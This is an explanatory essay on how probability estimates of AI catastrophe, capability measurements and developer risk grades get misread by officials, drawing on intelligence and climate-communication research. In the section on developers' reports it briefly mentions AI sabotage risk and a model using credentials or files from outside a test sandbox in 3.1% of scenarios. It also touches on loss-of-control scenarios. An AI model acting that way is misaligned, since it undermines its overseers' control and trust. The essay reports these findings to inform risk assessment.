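# Communicating probabilistic estimates of AI risk to decision-makers who prefer other answers

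## What the estimates are and why they meet resistance

Governments have begun to make decisions about artificial intelligence that depend on things nobody can yet observe, such as when AI will match human workers or whether people could lose control of a future system. Researchers, forecasters and AI companies answer such questions with estimates, which may be probabilities, ranges, dates or measured levels of what a system can do. Many of the officials, legislators, ministers and executives who can act on these estimates have reasons to hope for a different answer. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists have faced this problem for decades, and much of what researchers know about it comes from their fields. The problem is harder with AI because the worst events in question have no precedent and experts' estimates of their probability range from almost zero to near certainty.

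### Four kinds of estimate

The best-known estimate is the subjective probability of catastrophe, which insiders call p(doom). It is one person's judgement of how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a disaster on that scale. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose research laid much of the groundwork for today's AI, gave CNN a figure of 10% to 20% in August 2026 and described all such figures as gut feeling. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. The figure that drew the most notice in 2026 came in September, when Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill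 all humans*). "Doom" has no fixed meaning. Some people mean that every human dies, others that civilisation collapses or that humanity loses control over society, so two people who both say 15% may be talking about different events.

A date forecast gives the year by which AI will probably reach some level. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a large group of AI researchers in 2023 and published the results in October 2025. The median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey from 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares these results with prediction markets and models of computing power, whose central estimates now fall in the 2030s.

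Capability measurements describe systems that already exist. The research organisation METR tests AI models and reports their "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the human time to the agent's chance of success, and finds the duration at which that chance is 50%. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that by November 2026 the best models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks and that the horizon was doubling about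 every 3.6 months. These figures don't measure the probability of harm. Someone still has to make the argument that connects a 27-hour time horizon to a danger, and a reluctant reader can accept the measurement and still reject the argument.

Developers also grade the risk of their own models, usually in words. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic judged that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk of its models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Such a grade reduces a long argument about tests and safeguards to a few words, chosen by a company with a financial interest in them. Outsiders can check only part of that argument. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how far AI is speeding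 up the company's own research. Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but legislators could not inspect the redacted evidence behind them.

### What a probability of a single event means

A 10% chance of rain is easy to accept because it rained on about a tenth of the many past days like today. No comparable record exists for human extinction, so a probability of extinction is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects the event given what they know.

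A probability can describe an observer's knowledge of something already settled. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a coin that someone flips and covers before anyone looks. The coin already shows heads or tails, but the sensible probability of heads is one half because the observer doesn't know which. If the observer learns that heads faced up before the flip, the probability rises to about 51%. If the coin comes from a trickster, it may have two heads, and the probability could be one.

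Bets are the usual way to make a degree of belief precise. Someone who puts an event at 10% should think it fair to stake £1 for a return of £10 if the event happens. Nobody can collect on a bet about extinction, but a comparison can also make the belief precise. Someone who puts extinction at 10% should find it about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten.

The quality of such estimates depends on their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. To check it, an assessor takes all the events to which a forecaster gave a 10% chance and counts how many happened. If the forecaster is well calibrated, roughly one in ten did. The check needs many forecasts with known outcomes. One case proves little, since events given a 10% chance should sometimes happen.

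There is no such record for extinction, and waiting will barely help. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 0.1%. If humanity is still here in 2036, the first will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.9%. Survival would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.11, which should hardly change anyone's mind. If humanity is extinct, no one will be left to compare the forecasts. Forecasters can build a record on nearer questions, but Sarma and colleagues found that the study of AI timelines still lacks resolved forecasts for calibration, and skill at predicting next year's AI test scores may not carry over to predicting catastrophe.

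Officials who dislike an estimate can object that it cannot be checked, and they are partly right. Nobody has measured the risk of extinction from AI in the way that an insurer measures the risk of a house fire. But this weakens a 0.1% estimate as well as a 10% one, so it gives no reason to settle on a low number.

### Probability, range and confidence

In conversation, people tend to confuse three properties of an estimate. The probability is how likely the event is. The range is the interval in which the true value plausibly lies. The analytic confidence is how well founded the whole judgement is.

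Suppose an engineer has tested a type of valve 1,000 times and seen it fail 100 times, while a visitor to the factory has only looked at one. Both may put the chance of failure at 10%. The engineer can have high confidence in that figure and give a narrow range around it, about 8% to 12% by the usual statistical formula, while the visitor has almost no basis for it. Van der Bles and colleagues similarly distinguish direct uncertainty, about the fact or number itself, from indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the underlying evidence.

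*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays METR's best estimate that the capabilities of Anthropic's models are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) METR reported that much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain how to put it all together. A briefing that gives only the best estimate therefore makes the finding seem firmer than it is. Even the lower bound is a speed-up, though, and a decision-maker who hears only about the uncertainty could miss that.

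The most damaging mistake is to treat low confidence in an estimate as a low probability of the event. If the evidence for a 10% risk is thin, the true figure could be well below 10% or well above it.

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction that made the case for war. After the invasion, inspectors found no active weapons programmes. The Butler Review, the official inquiry of 2004, found no deliberate distortion, but it criticised the dossier for failing to make clear the intelligence committee's warnings about how limited its sources were. According to the review, the government had wanted a document it could use to argue for its policy, while the committee had meant to offer a dispassionate assessment. The government's preference affected how confidently the judgements were presented, while the judgements themselves could stay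 the same. A government that hoped to avoid a war could have used the same warnings to dismiss the whole assessment.

### Wanting an accurate answer and wanting a particular one

Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and the standard account is Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda distinguishes two goals that a person may bring to a question. An accuracy goal is the wish to reach the right answer, whatever it is, and it tends to bring to mind the memories, rules and arguments that seem most appropriate. A directional goal is the wish to reach a particular answer, and it tends to bring to mind those most likely to lead to that answer.

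However, people with a directional goal cannot simply believe what they like. Kunda argues that they try to build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and that they reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough evidence for it. They feel objective because they do not notice that they have searched only part of what they know. An official who dismisses an unwelcome estimate will therefore rarely say, or think, that it is inconvenient, but will find something wrong with it. How easily the official can do this depends partly on which questions the estimate left open.

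In experiments that Kunda reviews, however, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, and were less influenced by initial figures when judging probabilities. The expectation helped only when people had it before they saw the information. But in one study, people who expected to defend their predictions were more likely to make them less extreme when given irrelevant details, apparently because they thought harder about all the information. A conscientious minister with a long briefing may make the same mistake.

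An official who resists an estimate may not be engaged in motivated reasoning. Critics in the 1970s argued that people may reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions fit what they already believe, not because they want them to be true. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still lists as an open question how to tell whether a bias comes from motivation or from something else. Someone who has watched several technology scares fizzle out may doubt a 10% estimate in good faith. A person can also strongly want both an accurate answer and a particular one. Hutmacher and colleagues reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where the desire for a particular answer dominates and distorts the judgement.

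Decision-makers mostly have ordinary reasons to prefer other answers. Acting on a high estimate costs money and may delay products that bring jobs and tax revenue. If their party has taken a side, agreeing with the other side's experts may look like disloyalty. Hutmacher and colleagues review research in which political identity triggers motivated reasoning on many issues, from gun control to climate policy. Officials in Washington worry that caution will let China take the lead, and VandeHei and Allen describe AI companies as facing a similar dilemma between falling behind and losing control. A minister who has promised growth from AI in a dozen speeches would have to explain a change of mind. Preferences can also favour high estimates, for instance in an agency whose budget would grow with the danger.

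None of this is irrational as long as it affects the decision and not the probability estimate. Sarma and colleagues note that two decision-makers can accept identical forecasts and still choose differently, because they have different values, options and constraints. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent a loss of £50 billion. On a simple comparison of costs, it is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 2%, which is the decision threshold. An official who does not want to pay can argue openly about the threshold, by saying that the safeguard would not work or that the money would do more good elsewhere. Or the official can come to feel that the probability must be under 2%. The spending decision is the same, but in the second case reluctance to pay has changed the official's estimate of the risk.

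Preferences can influence how people interpret and use an estimate at several points. The forecaster chooses a word, a number or a range, and the reader judges from it how likely the event is. If the wording is ambiguous, the reader's wishes influence that judgment. The name, employer and party of the person who brought the estimate give the reader further reasons to trust or reject it. Finally, somebody has to decide whether the estimate changes anything. Forecasters have most control over the wording, but even readers with no stake in the answer misread it.

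## How words and numbers for probability are misread

### Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, one of the most important readers of such estimates, asked Sherman Kent, a senior intelligence official, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent describes the exchange in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

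Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had approved the sentence, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%, even though they had worked on the text together. The Yugoslav paper was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether members had disagreed in the same way over the earlier ones. Any group that negotiates a text line by line risks agreeing on a phrase without agreeing on a probability, because a vague phrase is often the one that everybody can accept.

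Kent proposed a short list of phrases as a remedy, each tied to a band of probabilities. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%, with a margin of 5 to 12 points around each. Kent reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives in front of it. On this list, a 10% risk of human extinction would fall under "almost certainly not".

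Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted the chart. One argued that it gave language a bogus precision. Their best point, which Kent accepted and deplored, was that many readers take in only the general drift, even when the writer has chosen "probable" with great care. Kent never got the chart printed in every estimate.

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey in which 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon assigned percentages to common expressions of probability. Wark defined consensus as at least 70% of answers falling within 10 percentage points of the most common one. "Probably" and "unlikely" met this standard. "Serious possibility" did not, and answers for it ranged mainly from 25% to 95%. "Could", "might" and "possibly" did not meet it either. Their most common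 reading was 50%, although a writer who says that something could happen may think it very improbable.

Policy officers also tended to give lower numbers than analysts. Analysts most often read "highly likely" as 90%, and policy officers as 80%. Wark administered the survey informally and warned that office politics or collusion might have affected the answers. Still, the respondents were the people who wrote and read such estimates, which is rare in this literature.

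### Fixed scales

Several institutions have since adopted scales like Kent's. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses seven phrases that run from "exceptionally unlikely" (under 1%) to "virtually certain" (over 99%). American intelligence agencies use the seven bands of a directive known as ICD 203, set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. NATO has a five-band scale, reproduced in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) compared the American scale with the one that Britain's Defence Intelligence then used, and found that the two scales differed on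 every phrase.

| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence | UK Defence Intelligence, 2015 | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or highly unlikely | under 10% | 5–20% | under 10% | under 10% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 20–45% | 15–20% | 10–40% |
| Likely | over 66% | 55–80% | 55–70% | 60–90% |
| Very or highly likely | over 90% | 80–95% | 75–85% | over 90% |

An analyst who puts the chance of an AI disaster at 15% would have to call it "very unlikely" in Washington and "unlikely" in a NATO paper. At 30%, it would be "unlikely" in both, but a "realistic possibility" on the 2015 British scale.

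The American scale has another weakness for AI risk. Its lowest band, "almost no chance", runs from 1% to 5%, and there is no phrase for anything smaller. This hardly matters for most intelligence questions, but it does matter in the earlier example of a £1 billion safeguard against a £50 billion loss, which is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 2%. "Almost no chance" covers probabilities on both sides of that threshold, so a decision-maker who has only the phrase can't tell whether to buy the safeguard.

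Analysts don't always use the scales either. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote or edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage followed ICD 203. The article proposes four bands in place of seven. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* notes that critics found the IPCC applied its framework inconsistently in its fifth assessment.

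### Do readers follow the scales?

A fixed scale helps only if readers know it, remember it and accept it over their own sense of the words. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested this with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Participants read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, each containing a phrase such as "very likely". For each sentence, they estimated the probability the authors intended and gave the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group had no guide to the phrases. A second group saw the IPCC's table defining them and could reopen it at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range next to each phrase.

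Readers interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Among those who could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, 52% gave "very unlikely" a range entirely above the IPCC's 10% limit, and only 6% gave "very likely" a range entirely above 90%.

The wording of the sentences may have caused some of this misreading. The researchers needed more examples of the phrases for low probabilities, so they rewrote four sentences, producing wording like "it is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". Readers who lose track of the negatives may well give the wrong number. But "very likely" appeared in plain sentences, and readers still took it to mean a lower probability than intended.

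Budescu, Por and colleagues then ran a much larger version, reported in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) gives the total as almost 11,000 valid responses. In half of the design, participants read the sentences and could look up the table, as in the IPCC's practice. In the other half, the sentences included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

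When the guide to the IPCC's probability phrases was in a separate table, 27% of readers' best estimates fell within the IPCC's range. When the range was printed in brackets in the same sentence as the phrase, 40% did, so three in five were still outside it. For "very unlikely", the share within the range rose from about 16% to 32%. The improvement appeared across samples and languages, and readers of different languages also interpreted the phrases more similarly when the numbers were in brackets.

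In an Australian version of this experiment, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 members of the public eight sentences from American intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" deteriorate. One group saw only the words. The second could click through to the ICD 203 table, the third could hover over the phrase to see its range, and the fourth saw the range in brackets.

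Wintle and colleagues measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. If the official range is 5–20% and a reader answers 1–15%, the two share 10 of the 19 points they span together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with no guide, 39% with the table, 40% with the hover text and 66% with brackets. Only about half of the readers who could open the table did, and they opened it for about two of the eight sentences.

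These percentages measure overlap, so they can't be compared directly with the climate results. On the climate study's measure, the share of best estimates inside the official range, Wintle's readers scored 59% with no guide and 82% with brackets. They did better than the climate study's readers even without a guide, partly because the ICD 203 bands are easier to understand. The IPCC's "likely" means anything above 66%, which includes everything the panel would call "very likely", but in ordinary speech someone who is 95% sure rarely says "likely". Wintle and colleagues cite work by Harris and colleagues in which readers' interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the scale gave both ends of a range, such as 66–100%, instead of only a "greater than" sign.

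When a forecast gives a numeric range, the probability word may be unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin tested this with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States, using the NATO scale. Participants read an intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians that used a phrase, a phrase with its range, or the range alone. The best estimate fell inside NATO's range for 40% of those who saw only words and for 69% of those in each of the other two groups, so adding "likely" to "60% to 90%" made no difference. Mandel and Irwin also discuss an earlier study of cancer treatment by Knapp and colleagues, in which readers overestimated the risk of side effects much more when they saw "common" with "up to 1 in 10" than when they saw "up to 1 in 10" alone.

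Another option is to redefine the phrases to match ordinary usage. Ho and colleagues used American answers from the big climate study to work out what people mean by them. They put "very likely" at about 65–100%, while the IPCC's range is 90–100%. About 40% of British and Australian readers' interpretations matched the new definitions, compared with about 26% for the official ones. Some of that gain is automatic, because wider ranges include more answers. The new definitions would also take away the only common phrase scientists have for being 95% sure. The same would happen with very low probabilities, where most AI catastrophe estimates lie.

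Apart from Ho's work with intelligence analysts, these experiments studied members of the public. Fewer experiments have tested how officials act on probabilities expressed in words or numbers.

### Why readers drift

Some people answer 50% without having interpreted the phrase. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, 37% of the people who saw only words answered within a point of 50%, compared with 6% of those who saw only numbers. Many of them seem to have meant "I don't know". The forecast was about whether "half" of the civilians would survive, which could have suggested the number 50, but the other groups read the same sentence, so this doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers excluded everyone who had answered about 50%, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" moved into the official ranges. Readers who seem to have taken a low risk for an even chance may therefore have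 formed no view of it.

Those who do form a view bring their own sense of how common the event is (its base rate). In the 1980s Thomas Wallsten and colleagues found that people gave a higher number to the same phrase when it described a more common event. "Likely" snow in December suggests a higher probability than "likely" snow in October. This makes sense as long as speaker and listener have roughly the same base rate in mind, but with extinction from AI they may not. One official may reason that predicted apocalypses never arrive and start near zero. Another may think of the many species that humans have wiped out and start much higher. If both are told that extinction is "unlikely", they will come away with different numbers.

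The severity of an outcome also affects how people read probability phrases, but the evidence on the direction of the effect is mixed. Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag argued in 2003 that speakers choose stronger words for worse events, so a 10% chance of a hurricane gets a stronger phrase than a 10% chance of snow flurries, and that listeners correct for this. The IPCC, however, uses the same phrase for any event with the same probability, so listeners correct for an exaggeration that isn't there and underestimate the probability of the worst outcomes. Adam Harris and Adam Corner found the opposite effect in 2011, when people took "unlikely" to mean a higher probability if the outcome was more severe. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the severity of extinction will push readers' estimates in a known direction.

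The direction of a phrase also matters. "There is some possibility" leads listeners to think of reasons why an event might happen, while "it is quite uncertain" leads them to think of reasons why it might not. Wintle and colleagues describe a study in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would be effective as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a control group had given the two phrases the same numeric probability. In Wintle's own data, readers also disagreed more about "unlikely" than about "likely".

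Kent noticed this problem. In a footnote to the chart, he imagined an analyst who thinks there is a 30% chance of something important. That chance is highly significant, but "improbable" will probably sound much more negative than the analyst intends. ICD 203 has the same problem. Every phrase it allows below 45%, from "unlikely" to "remote", draws attention to the chance that the event won't happen. An analyst who believed there was a 30% chance of losing control of an AI system would have to call that "unlikely", even though a 30% chance of it would be a national emergency. Kent advised using a few more words, and "there is about a 30% chance that" would be enough.

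### Percentages and "1 in 10"

Numbers remove most of this ambiguity, but a percentage can still be misread because speakers often don't say what it is a percentage of. In a study published in 2005, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Forecasters mean that it rains on about three in ten days with such a forecast, but many people thought it would rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day.

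Estimates of AI risk often leave a condition unstated. Some people use p(doom) to mean the overall chance of catastrophe from AI, while others mean the chance if someone builds a system far more capable than humans. If a researcher puts the second figure at 10% and thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds such a system in the period in question, the overall risk by that route is 5%. A newspaper can report either number as the researcher's estimate, and a minister who hears "10%" from one adviser and "5%" from another may think the advisers disagree.

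Saying "1 in 10" instead of "10%" is often recommended because people find frequencies easier to picture, and they do seem to picture them, which changes what they decide. In an experiment published in 2000, Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess the risk of violence professionally, whether they would discharge a patient from a mental hospital. When the clinicians read that patients like this one had a 20% chance of committing violence, 21% refused to discharge the patient. When they read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would commit violence, 41% refused. The researchers' explanation was that "20 out of 100" brings to mind actual violent patients, while "20%" remains abstract.

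The experiment shows that the format changed the decision, but not which group judged the risk better. A forecaster could therefore choose "1 in 10" to alarm a minister or "10%" to reassure one. For a one-off event, the frequency also needs an explanation, because there are not ten Earths of which one will be lost. The forecaster can use the example of the red ball in a bag of ten, or say "if I made ten forecasts like this, I would expect one to come true". Frequencies with different denominators are also harder to compare, because someone who hears "1 in 200" and "1 in 1,000" must remember that the bigger number is the smaller risk. "5 in 1,000" and "1 in 1,000" are easier to compare.

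### The time window

A probability also needs a stated time period. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The same risk would look much smaller as an annual figure.

Assume that the risk is constant, so that each year carries the same probability *p* of the event, given that it has not happened yet. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through ten is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself ten times. If the risk over the decade is 10%, then

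(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.90

*p* = 1 − 0.90^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

or about 1.05% a year. That is slightly more than the 1% that one gets by dividing by ten, because the later years count only if the earlier ones pass safely. Per month the figure is about 0.09%, or 1 in 1,140. Going the other way, eight decades at the same rate give 1 − 0.90^8, or about 57%.

The same constant risk can seem minor or urgent depending on the period it is stated for. Someone who hears "about 1% this year" is likely to treat it as a small risk and turn to more urgent matters. "10% within ten years" sounds like something a government should plan for, and "more likely than not within a child's lifetime" sounds like an emergency. The ICD 203 term would be "almost no chance" for the year, "very unlikely" for the decade and "likely" for an eighty-year lifetime.

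A 1978 experiment on seat belts suggests that the period a risk estimate covers affects how people respond to it. Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told some people that the chance of dying on a single car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million. They told others that the chance over a lifetime of about 40,000 trips was about 1 in 100. Both figures described the same driving, but around 10% of the first group said the information would make them use seat belts more, compared with 39% of the second. The study recorded people's stated intentions and did not observe their behaviour.

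A constant rate is doubtful for AI, since systems are becoming more capable each year. Suppose the risk is 0.2% a year for the first five years and 1.9% a year for the next five. This also comes to about 10% over the decade. But for a minister with four years left in office, the constant rate implies a 4.1% chance of disaster before leaving, and the rising rate implies 0.8%. If the more dangerous years come first, the figure is 7.4%. All three cases fit "10% over ten years", but they call for different timetables. A forecaster who has a view on the timing should give it, since otherwise most readers will assume, without noticing, that the risk is spread evenly.

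### Stories next to numbers

Most estimates come with an explanation of how the event might happen. The explanation helps people see that the event is possible, but it can also make the event seem more probable than the forecaster thinks it is.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 at a conference of professional forecasters. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more probable than the first, because it can't happen without the first. Yet the typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which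 made the break seem more plausible.

AI researchers may have made the kind of error that Tversky and Kahneman found. In Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Others estimated the probability that this would happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI. The second question covers only one way the outcome could happen, so its answers should be lower, but its median was 10% and the general question's was 5%. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may account for part of the gap.

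A stated number corrects this only for some readers. Nathan Dieckmann, Slovic and Ellen Peters reported in 2009 that when lay people read forecasts of terrorist attacks, each with a probability and a supporting narrative, those who were better with numbers relied more on the probability and those who were worse relied more on the narrative. So if a briefing gives a 10% probability and follows it with two gripping pages about an escaped AI, some officials may judge the risk mainly by the story. An official who finds the story far-fetched may also reject the 10%, although the forecaster may have added up many scenarios and included this one only as an illustration. It would help to state the story's share of the total, as in "I put the overall risk at 10%, and this scenario is perhaps a fifth of it," which gives the story a probability of about 2%.

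### "Low" and "very low" in developers' reports

AI developers mostly use words to rate the danger of their own systems. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage very low but not completely negligible. In November 2026, it rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

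The risk may have gone up between the two reports, but the grades don't establish that because they cover different events. The first concerned actions that contribute to a catastrophe, and the second concerned unsafe high-stakes behaviour, which could include things well short of one. Even if the events were the same, a reader could not tell from the words whether the risk had doubled, risen tenfold or hardly changed. Neither phrase, taken alone, specifies a period or the number of copies of the model in use, and both affect the total risk.

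"Low" isn't on the IPCC scale or in ICD 203, so readers have to interpret it from their own experience. The American nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for damage to a reactor's core, and an official from that field may take "very low" to mean roughly that. The head of Anthropic has put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 10% to 25%, so a researcher in that field might call 1% very low. The two readings differ by a factor of a hundred, yet each reader would think the phrase was clear. The evidence on base rates suggests that both would be interpreting it normally.

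The word "risk" adds a second ambiguity. In everyday speech, a low risk is an improbable one, but many professional risk assessors combine probability with severity, often in a grid with likelihood on one axis and consequences on the other. On such a grid, a 1% chance of a million deaths would not normally count as low. Mandel and Irwin point out that these grids often use ordered words with no numbers attached. A legislator who reads "low risk" needs to know whether the developer means probability alone or probability combined with severity.

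Readers can mistake a number elsewhere in a report for the probability behind its verdict. Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2, tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios. That is the rate of one kind of misbehaviour in tests that gave the model unusual opportunities for it, but a hurried reader could take "low" and "3.1%" as two versions of one estimate. The probability of a real-world disaster also depends on how often such opportunities arise, what the model would do with them and whether anyone would stop it.

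Some grades don't describe probability. In its August 2024 safety assessment of GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model "low" for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy and "medium" for persuasion. Those words referred to levels of capability that the company had defined in advance. "Low" for biological threats meant that the model gave little help to someone making a weapon, not that an attack was unlikely. An official comparing that "low" with Anthropic's would be comparing different quantities.

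Developers reasonably object to putting numbers on these grades, because a figure such as 0.5% might look as though someone had calculated the risk of sabotage from a formula, and no one has. Wintle and colleagues describe how Canadian intelligence analysts resisted at first when their unit began adding numbers to its forecasts, as in "very unlikely (1/10)", because they worried that readers would take them for scientific measurements. The analysts then got used to the numbers. The worry also applies to the words. If a company can decide that a risk is "very low" and not "low", its staff must have some idea of where one ends and the other begins, and they could publish that boundary. "We judge the probability below 1% over the next year, and this is a judgement and not a calculation" is no more precise than the company's thinking already has to be.

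### How the International AI Safety Report words disagreement

The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives governments a different kind of wording because it had to describe the opinion of a whole field. More than 100 experts produced it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with the backing of over 30 countries and international organisations. Experts disagree on the gravest question, the likelihood of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The report says current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas. Some experts find such scenarios implausible, and others think them likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so severe.

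This is an honest description of the disagreement, and it avoids the false unity of the 1951 Board. But readers learn little about probability from it, because an expert who puts loss of control at 1% and one who puts it at 40% could both belong to the second group. The report's first edition, in January 2025, distinguished experts who thought loss of control implausible, those who thought it likely and those who saw a "modest-likelihood" risk, all over the next several years. Three groups were an improvement on two, but "modest" has no number attached, and readers have to decide how many years count as several.

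"Some experts" could mean two dissenters in a hundred or half the field, and a reader who would like the risk to be small can choose the first. Grace and colleagues' survey shows that authors can report disagreement in numbers without pretending to resolve it. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those who answered may not be typical, and few of them study catastrophic risk, but a minister who reads the figures learns roughly what share of them put the risk that high and that the rest put it lower.

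## How capability measurements and date forecasts are misread

A time horizon of 27 hours and a forecast of 2047 both depend on definitions that news stories and briefings often leave out, so they can be misread even though hours and years look clearer than "low risk". METR's graph of time horizons matters to governments because it is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, as *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* points out.

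### How METR computes a time horizon

METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the original study, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR counts only the successful attempts and uses the geometric mean of their times as the length of the task. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. One of the original paper's main authors estimates, in clarifications published in January 2026, that ordinary averages would have made the task lengths about 25% longer (METR, 2026).

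AI models then attempt the same tasks with no time limit. The curve that METR fits to each model's results is S-shaped, has two adjustable numbers and can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%.

In August 2025 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. tdo (2025) posted these figures on the forum LessWrong, in *tdko's Shortform*. They imply that *b* is about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a task that takes a person one hour, and about a 26% chance on one that takes a full working day. For 98% reliability, the task would have to take a person little more than a minute. That last figure is only an extrapolation, and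 METR says in its clarifications that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

METR also plots the models' horizons against their release dates and calculates the doubling time from the slope. In the original study it was about seven months, which means the horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year. Kinniment and colleagues now estimate about 3.6 months, which means it grows tenfold in a year.

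### What 27 hours does not mean

A model's 27-hour horizon refers to the time a skilled person would need for a task, and METR notes that models usually finish much faster. The most natural mistake is to think the model can work unattended for 27 hours, but the figure doesn't measure how long a model can run before it goes wrong.

Many accounts also leave out the 50% success rate. Two days after METR published its November figures, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that models could complete tasks that take an expert about a working week. Neither the headline nor the summary under it includes the failure rate. A minister who reads them could reasonably conclude that a department can hand over a week's work and get it back finished, but the model would fail about half the time on tasks at its horizon. "A working week" also overstates the horizon, since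 27 hours is only about three and a half working days.

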